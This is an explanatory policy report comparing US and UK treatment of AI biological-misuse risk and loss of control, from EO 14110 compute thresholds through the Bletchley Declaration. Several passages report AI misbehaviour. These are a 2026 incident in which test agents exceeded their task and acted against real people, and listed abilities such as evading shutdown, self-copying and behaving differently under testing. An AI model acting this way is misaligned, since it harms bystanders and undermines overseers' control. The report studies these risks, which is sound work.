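The order also required reports on any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Tim Fist estimated that such a cluster would need about 40 days to reach 10²⁶ operations if it ran at a typical 30% of its capacity. At the same rate, it would reach 10²³ in just under an hour.

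### Which models were above the line?

The larger of the two examples closely matches a real model. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese biotech company, spent the first half of 2023 training xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens of protein data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey of nearly a hundred models, estimates that the training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the biological threshold. That is roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released three years earlier.

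More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also found that the training compute of biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. If that had continued, many developers would have exceeded the threshold with their next model. But *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, a later update by Villalobos and Atanasov covering more than 360 models, found that growth was rapid between 2017 and 2021 and then slowed notably.

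So the rule covered very few models. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead listed three publicly known models above the 10²³ threshold: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Halstead also said the rule might apply to only one model. That would probably be ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, because xTrimoPGLM's developers were in China, beyond the reach of an American reporting rule, and Galactica was trained mostly on ordinary text.

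Evo 2, a more recent DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters, so by the formula its training would have reached the threshold after about 420 billion tokens. It very probably exceeded the threshold, because Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists it among the largest biology-specific models and finds that reported training runs in the field go up to about 10²⁴ operations.

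### Advice and design

A chatbot can explain what people already know, whereas a biological sequence model might help an attacker design something new. Sequence models learn patterns in DNA or proteins, much as chatbots learn patterns in text, and some can propose sequences that do not exist in nature.

The likely users differ too. Halstead thought novices were unlikely to succeed with biological tools, which require scientific knowledge and programming skill. The greater worry was that skilled people might use them to make something worse than any known pathogen. A chatbot could eventually let beginners use these tools by choosing one, running it and turning the results into laboratory instructions, but Halstead judged that chatbots were not yet good enough to do this.

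The order gives no reason for either threshold. According to Paul Scharre of CNAS, officials said they wanted the general threshold to cover future systems but not existing ones. For the biological threshold, CNAS offers only an outsider's interpretation from Fist, who thought it was an attempt to cover narrow models. He approved because he considered such models "a pretty clear way for someone to cause a lot of harm" in the near term. In July, he had complained that the voluntary commitments seemed to leave out specialised systems.

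Fist's example was the drug-discovery program that had generated 40,000 toxic molecules. The lower threshold would not have applied to that program, however much computing it used, because it worked with small chemical molecules rather than biological sequences. Most of the other evidence officials saw in 2023 was about chatbots, so they had seen much less evidence about the biological sequence models that the order's lower threshold covered.

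The size of existing models probably explains the number better than any measurement of danger. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the general threshold. Meta had used at least 10²² to train its protein model ESM2-15B, one of the largest models in biology. If officials wanted thresholds a little above the leading Western models in each field, they would have arrived at roughly 10²⁶ and 10²³. If so, the thousandfold gap is no evidence that they considered biological models a thousand times more dangerous. They would also have either overlooked xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese model that already exceeded the biological threshold when Biden signed the order, or decided that a Chinese model did not matter for an American reporting rule.

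CSET concluded that biological models would get more oversight than general-purpose ones. That is true of two models of the same size, but the order imposed the same duties on both kinds of model once they passed their thresholds, and it set no stricter tests for biological ones.

### What counts as "primarily" biological?

The order did not define "primarily". If it means more than half of the training data, the lower threshold would not apply to a model trained on a vast amount of biological data, as long as the model was trained on even more data of other kinds.

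Epoch AI described how this could happen. A general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically learns from about 10 trillion tokens. Its developer could include every known protein sequence, around 7 billion of them. If the average protein has 300 amino acids, these sequences would make up 2.1 trillion tokens, or 21% of the data. The developer would then have used about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations on proteins, which is 21 times the biological threshold. It would still have nothing to report, because proteins were a minority of the data and the model as a whole was below 10²⁶.

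Galactica is a real example on a smaller scale. It was trained on data that included protein and gene databases, using more than 10²³ operations. Halstead counted it among the models over the threshold, while Epoch AI thought it was probably exempt because most of its data was not biological.

Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI, compared two hypothetical models in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. The first model's training data was 60% biological. The second's was 40% biological, but it had twice as much data overall. If the first trained on 1 trillion tokens, only it would count as primarily biological, even though it would have 600 billion biological tokens and the second would have 800 billion.

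Encode Justice suggested that officials either specify a percentage or count the total amount of biological data, but acknowledged problems with both. A percentage would still miss large models trained on mixed data, and a fixed total would go out of date as model designs improved. Counting the total is better suited to the danger, because adding unrelated text to a model's training data does not remove what it has learned about proteins.

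### How well does compute predict danger?

For chatbots, more training compute has generally meant more ability, which makes compute a reasonable first filter. Halstead doubted that this held for biological tools because they do such different jobs. One might predict the shape of a protein and another how easily a virus spreads, and the second could be much more dangerous even if it was trained with far less compute.

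Epoch AI's later survey of 1,196 models supports this view. It found that progress in the field seemed to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power, which might matter even less for the abilities most relevant to misuse. This was a considerable change of emphasis, because Epoch AI had used the 10²³ threshold to select models for its earlier survey.

The developers of Evo 2 and of the downloadable version of ESM3, for example, removed certain viral and other pathogen sequences before training. This barely changes the number of operations, but it may greatly reduce how much the model could help someone design a virus. The protection is limited because anyone who downloads such a model can train it further on the missing sequences. This extra training may need very little compute, and the order did not say whether to add it to the compute used for the original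 model.

Other proposals therefore combined compute with the kind of data. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommended that regulators begin with two groups of models: those trained with very large amounts of compute, such as more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large quantities of biological data, and those trained with less compute on especially sensitive biological data. The largest biology-specific training runs used around 10²⁴ operations, so at that threshold the proposal would have covered only models in the second group.

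In October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute looked beyond sequence models when it asked for public comment in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). Its examples included tools for designing small molecules, simulating experiments and automating laboratory work. Many of these would fall outside a rule about DNA, RNA and protein data.

A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A developer can estimate training compute before starting work, and an official can check the figure without making anything dangerous. Testing a biological tool directly is harder. Red-teamers can compare a chatbot's answer with what experts already know, but as Halstead pointed out, they might have to make a new virus to test a design for one. Halstead proposed instead that governments regularly review the published research on existing tools and keep the results private.

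### A definition written for chatbots

The lower threshold also fits badly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The reporting duty applied to companies developing such models, but a protein model might be too specialised or too small to count as one. For example, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which is above the biological threshold, but the definition requires at least tens of billions of parameters.

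The order can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, a model had to meet the definition as well as the threshold, so the lower threshold would have applied to almost no models. On the wider reading, exceeding the threshold was enough. The text favours the wider reading, since it applies the reporting requirements to "any model" above either threshold. Fist and Epoch AI both read it that way.

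Even on the wider reading, the reports were better suited to chatbots. The interim rule's question about access to biological weapons makes sense for a chatbot advising a beginner, but a company with a design tool for specialists might have had no test results to report.

### The Commerce Department's draft rule

The Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models. It then published a draft of a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Under the draft, companies would notify the department every quarter about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had started or planned within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions.

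The text of the rule did not include the biological threshold. In the introduction, officials said only that they would deal with models above 10²³ in "a separate survey". They gave no date for the survey and did not explain the decision.

One possible reason is the kind of organisation involved. Officials expected the draft rule to apply to at most 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and certified on that basis that it would not burden small organisations. The biological threshold might have made this harder to certify. Epoch AI's later survey found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, and put the cost of a 10²⁴-operation training run in the high millions of dollars. A 10²³-operation run might therefore cost less than $1 million, which a well-funded laboratory or start-up could afford.

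The draft settled some details that would have mattered to biologists. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the usual estimate does, and defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres. But it left "primarily" undefined and repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its requirement of tens of billions of parameters. Four months after the draft appeared, Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out.

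The European Union later used the same number in guidelines that appear to leave out some of the biological models the American order had singled out for reporting. According to Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now*, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10²³ and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Some biological models pass the first test but not the second.

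### The general threshold three years later

When Biden signed the order, companies seemed likely to pass the general threshold soon. Scharre noted that the computing power used for large models was doubling roughly every ten months. At that rate, a fivefold increase over GPT-4 would take about 23 months.

Companies managed to build much better models without using that much computing. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic later clarified that the figure included the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Another forum user replied that Anthropic's largest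 models might still have been above 10²⁶.

So if the order had stayed in force with its original threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models. Amodei gave senators part of the reason in July 2023, when he said the efficiency of AI algorithms was doubling every year. After three years at that rate, 10²⁶ operations would achieve as much as 8 × 10²⁶ had at the start. The order allowed the Commerce Department to lower the threshold to keep up, but the department's 2024 draft kept the original figure.

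The order had no separate threshold for loss of control. A model that might deceive its developers or copy itself was subject only to the general threshold, which was too high to cover GPT-4, the model that the Alignment Research Center had tested for self-replication. A lower threshold for such models would have been hard to write because, unlike biological models, they can't be identified by the kind of data they are trained on.

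In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something closer to a threshold for loss of control. AI companies would agree on a series of limits, and each company would promise not to cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

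## How did the British government's papers weigh biological misuse against loss of control?

The British government treated biological misuse and loss of control more evenly in its 2023 papers than the White House did in Executive Order 14110. Officials wrote at greater length about loss of control than about biological weapons, but presented it as the more speculative danger. That summer, a taskforce that ministers had set up for a different purpose had begun hiring people to study both.

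### The Taskforce changes direction

On 24 April 2023, ministers announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind chatbots. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce was meant to give Britain "sovereign" abilities in this kind of AI and to get businesses and public services to adopt it. Ministers wanted the technology to be safe and reliable, partly so that people would trust it enough to use it. They did not mention weapons or loss of control.

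Six weeks later, Matt Clifford, who was advising Rishi Sunak on the Taskforce, discussed both risks. Clifford, an entrepreneur who also chaired a government research agency, told TalkTV that people could use AI "today to create new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyber attacks, as reported in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He treated existential risk as a separate, longer-term matter. His claim about biology went further than the government's papers that October, in which officials judged that current systems had only a limited effect on biological risk.

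On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the Taskforce, and made safety research a key focus before the autumn summit. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, adds that AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models, but it still named neither biological misuse nor loss of control.

Hogarth was more specific in September, when he renamed the organisation. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave two examples of the risks it would evaluate: models that were better at writing software could increase cyber threats, and models better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. The report did not mention loss of control by name.

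But several of its advisers and partners worked on that problem. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, who had warned senators about loss of control in July, and Paul Christiano, who had co-founded the Alignment Research Center. Three other members were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The remaining two were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising doctor. Hogarth introduced none of the seven as a specialist in biological weapons. The first partners included ARC Evals, which had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, and RAND, which was testing the use of chatbots in planning biological attacks.

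Hogarth measured his progress in recruitment by adding up the researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. It excluded laboratory experience in fields such as virology, which gave the Taskforce an incentive to hire AI researchers. Some of those it hired came from groups that study alignment, and the Taskforce probably had to rely on partners for much of its biological expertise.

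By its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had 11 partners. They included Gryphon Scientific, which had tested Anthropic's models for biological risks, and Apollo Research, which tries to detect deceptive alignment, where a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The Taskforce said it was working with Apollo to understand the potential loss of human control over AI. It also announced ten-minute demonstrations for the summit, one each on loss of human control, misuse (which included biological risk), societal harm and unpredictable progress.

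### Which danger was the summit for?

In September, senior figures emphasised different dangers to different audiences. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that the summit would counter the risk of "losing control of the machines", according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). Three days later, the Guardian's *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023) reported that British officials were touring the world to build support for a joint statement that would warn about rogue actors using AI to kill on a large scale.

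The UK Government focused its introduction to the summit on both dangers but described misuse more fully. Officials used 37 words on misuse, with biological attack as the first example, and warned that people could die. They used 23 words on loss of control and did not explain what an uncontrolled system might do. In the next paragraph, on why countries needed to talk, they mentioned misuse by "non-state actors" again but not loss of control.

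The UK government's press release for Sunak's speech at the end of October, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, was slightly clearer. It described loss of control as AI systems acting on their own in ways that do not match people's intentions, and gave cyber attacks and the design of bioweapons as examples of misuse.

### Word counts in the discussion paper

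The UK government published three papers to accompany the speech. The main one, *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper for the summit with chapters on societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its passage on "dual use science" covers biological and chemical weapons together.

| Part of the discussion paper | Approximate length | How officials described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use science | 400 words | Limited effect so far; experts disagree about its size |
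| Cyber attacks | 750 words | Likely to make existing risks significantly worse |
| Loss of control | 1,250 words | Catastrophe is "hypothetical and hotly disputed" |

The discussion of loss of control is about three times as long as that of biological and chemical weapons combined, partly because officials had to explain how loss of control could happen. They described two routes. In one, people gradually hand important decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, and taking those decisions back becomes harder and harder. Officials argued that organisations already rely on systems that do not do what people intend, citing recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist material and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients.

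In the other route, an AI system actively works to increase its influence. Officials said the system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so despite people trying to stop it. The disposition might come from an unintended goal, since many goals are easier to achieve with more power. A person might also deliberately give the system such an aim, in which case misuse would lead to loss of control.

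The paper gives some early evidence for the second requirement. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a chatbot set up to favour one opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. The paper also discusses hacking and self-replication. It says no existing system could survive, copy itself and adapt on its own, although researchers had found that AI agents could do some of the relevant tasks.

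The passage on biology is less theoretical. Officials wrote that chatbots could already tailor scientific advice to the user, help design and troubleshoot some laboratory experiments, and suggest how to acquire materials. A model connected to laboratory robots could instruct them directly. But officials also wrote that significant barriers to new laboratory work remained, and that it was unclear whether chatbots added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for this.

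That was a fair criticism of the published evidence, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and the MIT classroom exercise. Officials were therefore telling summit delegates that the best-known warnings about biological misuse lacked a proper comparison.

By a rough count, officials mentioned scepticism or disagreement seven times in the chapter on loss of control and twice in the passage on dual-use science. Relative to length, the rates are almost the same, but the doubts differed in kind. Experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk. On loss of control, some thought that systems with the necessary abilities might never exist, and others doubted that anyone could judge such scenarios at all.

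The word counts also leave out relevant material elsewhere in the paper. In a chapter on technical problems, officials called preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals "an unsolved research problem", which adds to the paper's coverage of loss of control. They said the "overarching risk" was that people might lose trust in AI and so miss its benefits. The paper was not government policy. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Bengio and Christiano from the Taskforce's board, but they did not necessarily agree with the result.

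Officials left powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold outside the paper's scope, but they still discussed AlphaFold 2 and similar tools in the passage on biology. They did so because chatbots could make these tools easier to use, and because developers often release the tools openly, which makes safeguards difficult. Four days later, Biden signed an order with a separate reporting threshold for biological sequence models, while the British government, which saw some of the same danger, proposed no equivalent rule.

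### The intelligence assessment and the scientists' scenarios

The two companion papers differ sharply from each other. One drew partly on intelligence assessments and looked no further than 2025. In the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, officials judged that digital risks such as hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse images were the most likely and would have the greatest impact. They also listed six of the most significant risks that could materialise by 2025:

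1. cyber attacks
2. new digital vulnerabilities in systems that use AI
3. loss of trust in information
4. political and social influence
5. insecure use and misuse within organisations
6. instructions for weapons, including chemical, biological and radiological ones

Biological weapons therefore share last place on the list with other weapons. Officials did not say the list was in order of importance, but they had ranked digital risks highest elsewhere in the paper. They thought AI could help people gather knowledge for an attack, but that the need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks by terrorists using AI. On the assessment's probability scale, "almost certain" means 95–100%.

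This was more cautious than what Dario Amodei had told senators, but it did not contradict him. His forecast was for two to three years ahead, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The officials mostly considered the next 18 months, to about April 2025, and added that any extra risk from AI speeding up fields such as biotechnology would probably come after 2025.

The assessment does not cover loss of control. One likely reason is the short period it covers, since even people who worried about losing control of AI mostly expected it later. Officials warned of unanticipated risks from AI's unpredictability but did not discuss a system that resists correction.

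The other companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science, which had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. It lists eight categories of future risk. Giving new capabilities to a malicious actor is first, loss of human control sixth, and overreliance on AI seventh. But existential risk has its own section, in which officials wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future systems.

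They immediately added that many experts thought it very unlikely and saw few plausible ways it could happen. An AI system would need control over something important, such as weapons or finance, and the ability to defeat attempts to stop it. Officials listed several abilities that would make this more likely:

- acting with greater autonomy
- evading shutdown or oversight, including by copying itself
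- cooperating with other capable systems
- behaving differently during testing
- improving itself

The paper's five scenarios for 2030 also include both dangers. In the first, developers release powerful AI agents openly, and intelligence services begin to notice terrorist groups trying to use them to develop bioweapons. In the fourth, a company launches a system it calls artificial general intelligence. The system passes its safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it has detected the testing and is hiding something.

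These scenarios are not forecasts, and officials deliberately left out any that were largely benign. They pointed out that many of the people predicting artificial general intelligence soon had a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts usually could not inspect the most advanced systems. The biological evidence had the same problems, since Anthropic had paid for the study with Gryphon and kept the details private.

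### Sunak's speech and the headlines

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said the papers provided "a stark warning" and then named four groups of dangers. AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction, and criminals could use it for cyber attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. Finally, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely.

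This order nearly reversed that of the intelligence assessment, which put weapons last and gave digital crime the highest rating. Sunak did not mention that experts disagreed about the biological risk or that the effect so far was limited. The officials' papers support his statement that AI "could" make such weapons easier to build, but they give little reason to put that danger first.

Sunak's sentence on chemical and biological weapons is 15 words long, while his passage on loss of control runs to more than 100. The latter is longer because he quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and then tried to reassure people, saying that they did not need to lose sleep over it "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. The statement does not say that loss of control would cause extinction, but Sunak connected the two.

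Many headlines focused on loss of control, the danger Sunak had called the least likely. HuffPost UK ran *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak*, and The Herald in Scotland chose the same danger for its headline. The Herald's report opened with the claim that AI could "soon" become superintelligent, although Sunak had given no date. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* put extinction in the headline and bioweapons in the line below. For GB News, Cooke (2023), in *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*, also put extinction ahead of chemical weapons.

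Other news reports also put weapons first, as Sunak had. The Daily Express put chemical weapons in its headline, *Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons* (Spyro, 2023). A BBC story, republished by FBC News as *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* (2023), had a neutral headline but began with chemical and biological weapons. Reuters' *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (Sandle, 2023) mentioned weapons first and AI escaping human control at the end of the same sentence.

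These few reports are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the coverage differed from July's, when American reporters concentrated on Amodei and biological weapons. Unlike Amodei, Sunak cited no study on weapons and gave no date for them, and he quoted a sentence containing the word "extinction".

### The complaint about present harms

Computer Weekly reported some critics' complaint that the government was putting speculative catastrophes ahead of the harms AI was already causing. Unions warned that Sunak's light-touch approach failed to protect workers from exploitation, according to Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023). The complaint about speculative catastrophes applied to biological misuse as well as loss of control, because neither had yet hurt anyone, whereas biased algorithms and AI-assisted fraud had.

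Other critics focused on the forecasts or the lack of legislation. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor, cautioned that extrapolation is very inexact. Peter Kyle, Labour's science spokesman, told The Independent that the government had still not made concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models.

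The government had replied to the first complaint before Sunak spoke. In its introduction to the summit, it said the choice of two risks was "not to minimise" misinformation, discrimination and the automation of jobs. It thought existing bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and each country's own policies could better deal with them. Officials also promised the summit would include some discussion of elections, bias, crime and online safety.

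This division of labour was defensible, because a two-day meeting of about 100 people could not cover everything and few international bodies were working on the most advanced models. But for domestic policy, officials pointed to the March white paper, which had proposed no new AI law. They were therefore referring people worried about discrimination at work to a process that might not produce any new protection.

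The Government Office for Science partly agreed with the critics. It wrote that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that work on today's harms would likely help prepare for some later ones. Amodei had made a similar argument to senators, though for him the nearer risk was biological misuse.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

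In his speech, Sunak also announced the AI Safety Institute, which took over the Taskforce's work. He said it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". Its first three priorities, according to the trade association techUK, were evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research and sharing information. None of these favoured biological misuse or loss of control over the other. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, the institute had more than 30 technical staff and was publishing its first technical account of its model tests.

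The Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. They also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which dropped part of what Sunak had promised.

The new name sounds better suited to misuse, since "security" usually means protection against an attacker. Testing for misuse has been a large part of the work. The AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had studied more than 30 advanced systems, in subjects including cyber, chemistry and biology. But it also continued to work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment and on ways to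 keep AI systems under human control.

In 2026 one of the AI Security Institute's misuse tests went wrong in a way that resembled loss of control. The institute had given AI agents internet access during a cyber test so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. It reported that August that, in a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the paused tests.

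This evidence was much more concrete than any in the British papers of 2023, in which officials wrote that AI agents often got stuck in loops and failed at crucial steps. The institute could still halt its tests, so this was not the permanent loss of control that officials described in the discussion paper. But people had set the agents a limited task, and the agents had exceeded it without being told to.

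Biological risk received more political attention that autumn. On 13 October, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reported that the institute had found models were better at answering biology questions but still had trouble designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

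Eleven days later, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to help protect the country against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, about 20 times the Alignment Project's backing at launch. The comparison is rough because the lab is meant to use AI to build defences as well as respond to risks from AI. Still, there is no sign of a similarly large British programme for loss of control.

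The institute's work on both dangers depends on access to new models. Sunak said in 2023 that Britain was especially well placed to create the institute because companies were willing to provide that access. But in 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Members of Parliament then questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI's dangers, and he acknowledged "risks to national security". That October, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

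## What did governments agree at Bletchley Park?

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a short statement called the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration gives misuse and control problems roughly equal weight and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It does not mention weapons. The summit's private discussions were more specific. Participants at one table discussed biological and chemical weapons, and participants at another raised the possibility of pausing some AI development.

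### Who agreed, and to what

The 28 countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later. The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The Declaration is a political statement and creates no legal duties. It has no penalties, budget or procedure for ratification, and it ends with a list of the countries "represented" rather than signatures. Its strongest verb is "resolve", which the governments used four times, always about cooperation, dialogue or research. They "encourage" companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous abilities. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times.

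Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, was heartened that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had agreed on priorities. But he wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that the real test would be cooperation on "the concrete governance steps that need to follow".

The next day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them.

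### The risk paragraph

One paragraph of the Declaration deals with the dangers of frontier AI. In it, the governments wrote that substantial risks "may" arise from two sources, first "potential intentional misuse" and then "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The phrase "issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", since it could describe a chatbot that ignores an instruction as well as a system that nobody can shut down. The Declaration does not mention extinction or existential risk, although Rishi Sunak had quoted the statement on extinction six days earlier.

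The governments said both problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what frontier models can do. They were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". Cybersecurity is listed first, which alphabetical order does not explain. A separate clause then gives disinformation as an example of a risk that AI may amplify.

The words "such risks" refer to problems of control as well as misuse. On a literal reading, the governments were worried both that someone might use AI to do harm with biotechnology and that AI might cause such harm without anyone intending it. For example, an AI running an automated laboratory might make something dangerous while pursuing a badly specified goal. Later in the paragraph, the governments warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

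The Declaration's term "biotechnology" covers a whole field, including medicines and crops. The text does not mention biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although two days earlier Biden had signed an order that named all four. In September, British officials were reportedly seeking support for a joint statement about rogue actors using AI to kill on a large scale, but the final text does not mention such actors. The most likely reason for the general wording is that 28 governments, including rivals, could accept it more easily.

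Summaries of the paragraph left out different parts. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as three key areas of risk, but omitted control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of the summit, mentions misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity, but not biotechnology.

### The roundtables on misuse and loss of control

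Delegates discussed the risks and possible responses at eight roundtables on the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains a summary of each. Britain published these summaries as summit chair, not as statements of its own policy. Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired the roundtable on misuse, and Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the one on loss of control.

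| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | Make it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyber attacks or design biological or chemical weapons | Relatively easy to control, and not an existential risk |
| Future models | The risks will grow as models become more capable and more widely available | Unclear whether anyone could build a system that substantially evades control, but too little evidence to rule out an existential threat |
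| Proposed action | Government action to complement companies' safeguards, especially on testing, and urgent research | Testing in secure environments, keeping some decisions away from AI, and possibly restricting or pausing some development |

The summary's finding on misuse went a little further than the previous week's British discussion paper, in which officials wrote that it was unclear whether chatbots added anything to a web search. The summary cites no evidence for "slightly easier", and it covers cyber attacks and two kinds of weapon in one sentence, so readers cannot tell how much of the effect applied to biology.

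On loss of control, the summary gives three reasons for thinking current models were manageable: they needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal and could do little in the real world. It adds that future models were likely to improve in all three respects.

Participants in the misuse discussion thought AI was already helping attackers, and they called for "global and decisive action now". Only the summary of the loss-of-control discussion mentions a pause, and it does so very tentatively. It says it "may" be suitable to consider greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", depending on whether governments could stop bad actors from getting around it. No government had adopted the idea of a pause after the open letter in March, but the British government had now published a document that raised it.

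The less immediate danger attracted the more drastic proposal for a good reason. Refusal training and DNA screening let companies keep building models, but if nobody knows how to control a more capable system, the safest option may be to wait before building it. The attention a danger gets may therefore depend on how well people have demonstrated it, while the remedy depends more on how severe and reversible the outcome could be.

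This comparison relies on two short summaries, and neither shows how many participants supported each point. A pause would also have delayed some misuse, and the loss-of-control summary itself mentions models that are "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled".

Other tables made points relevant to both dangers. One group, particularly worried about misuse, pointed out that developers cannot withdraw an openly released model after discovering that it is dangerous. The scientists' table wanted "non-removable off switches". None of this could have shaped the Declaration, because the UK government announced it in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) while the talks were still going on.

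### Harris's speech in London

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London that same day, before joining the summit on 2 November. Her speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), was much more direct about biology than the Declaration. After mentioning cyber attacks on an unprecedented scale, she warned of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions".

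Harris said that people often called these two kinds of misuse the "existential threats of AI". She did not mention AI escaping human control, though many of the researchers who had warned of extinction were thinking mainly of that.

She then argued that other threats were already doing harm and also felt existential to the people affected. She gave four examples:

- an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm
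- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes
- a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition
- a public that cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-generated disinformation

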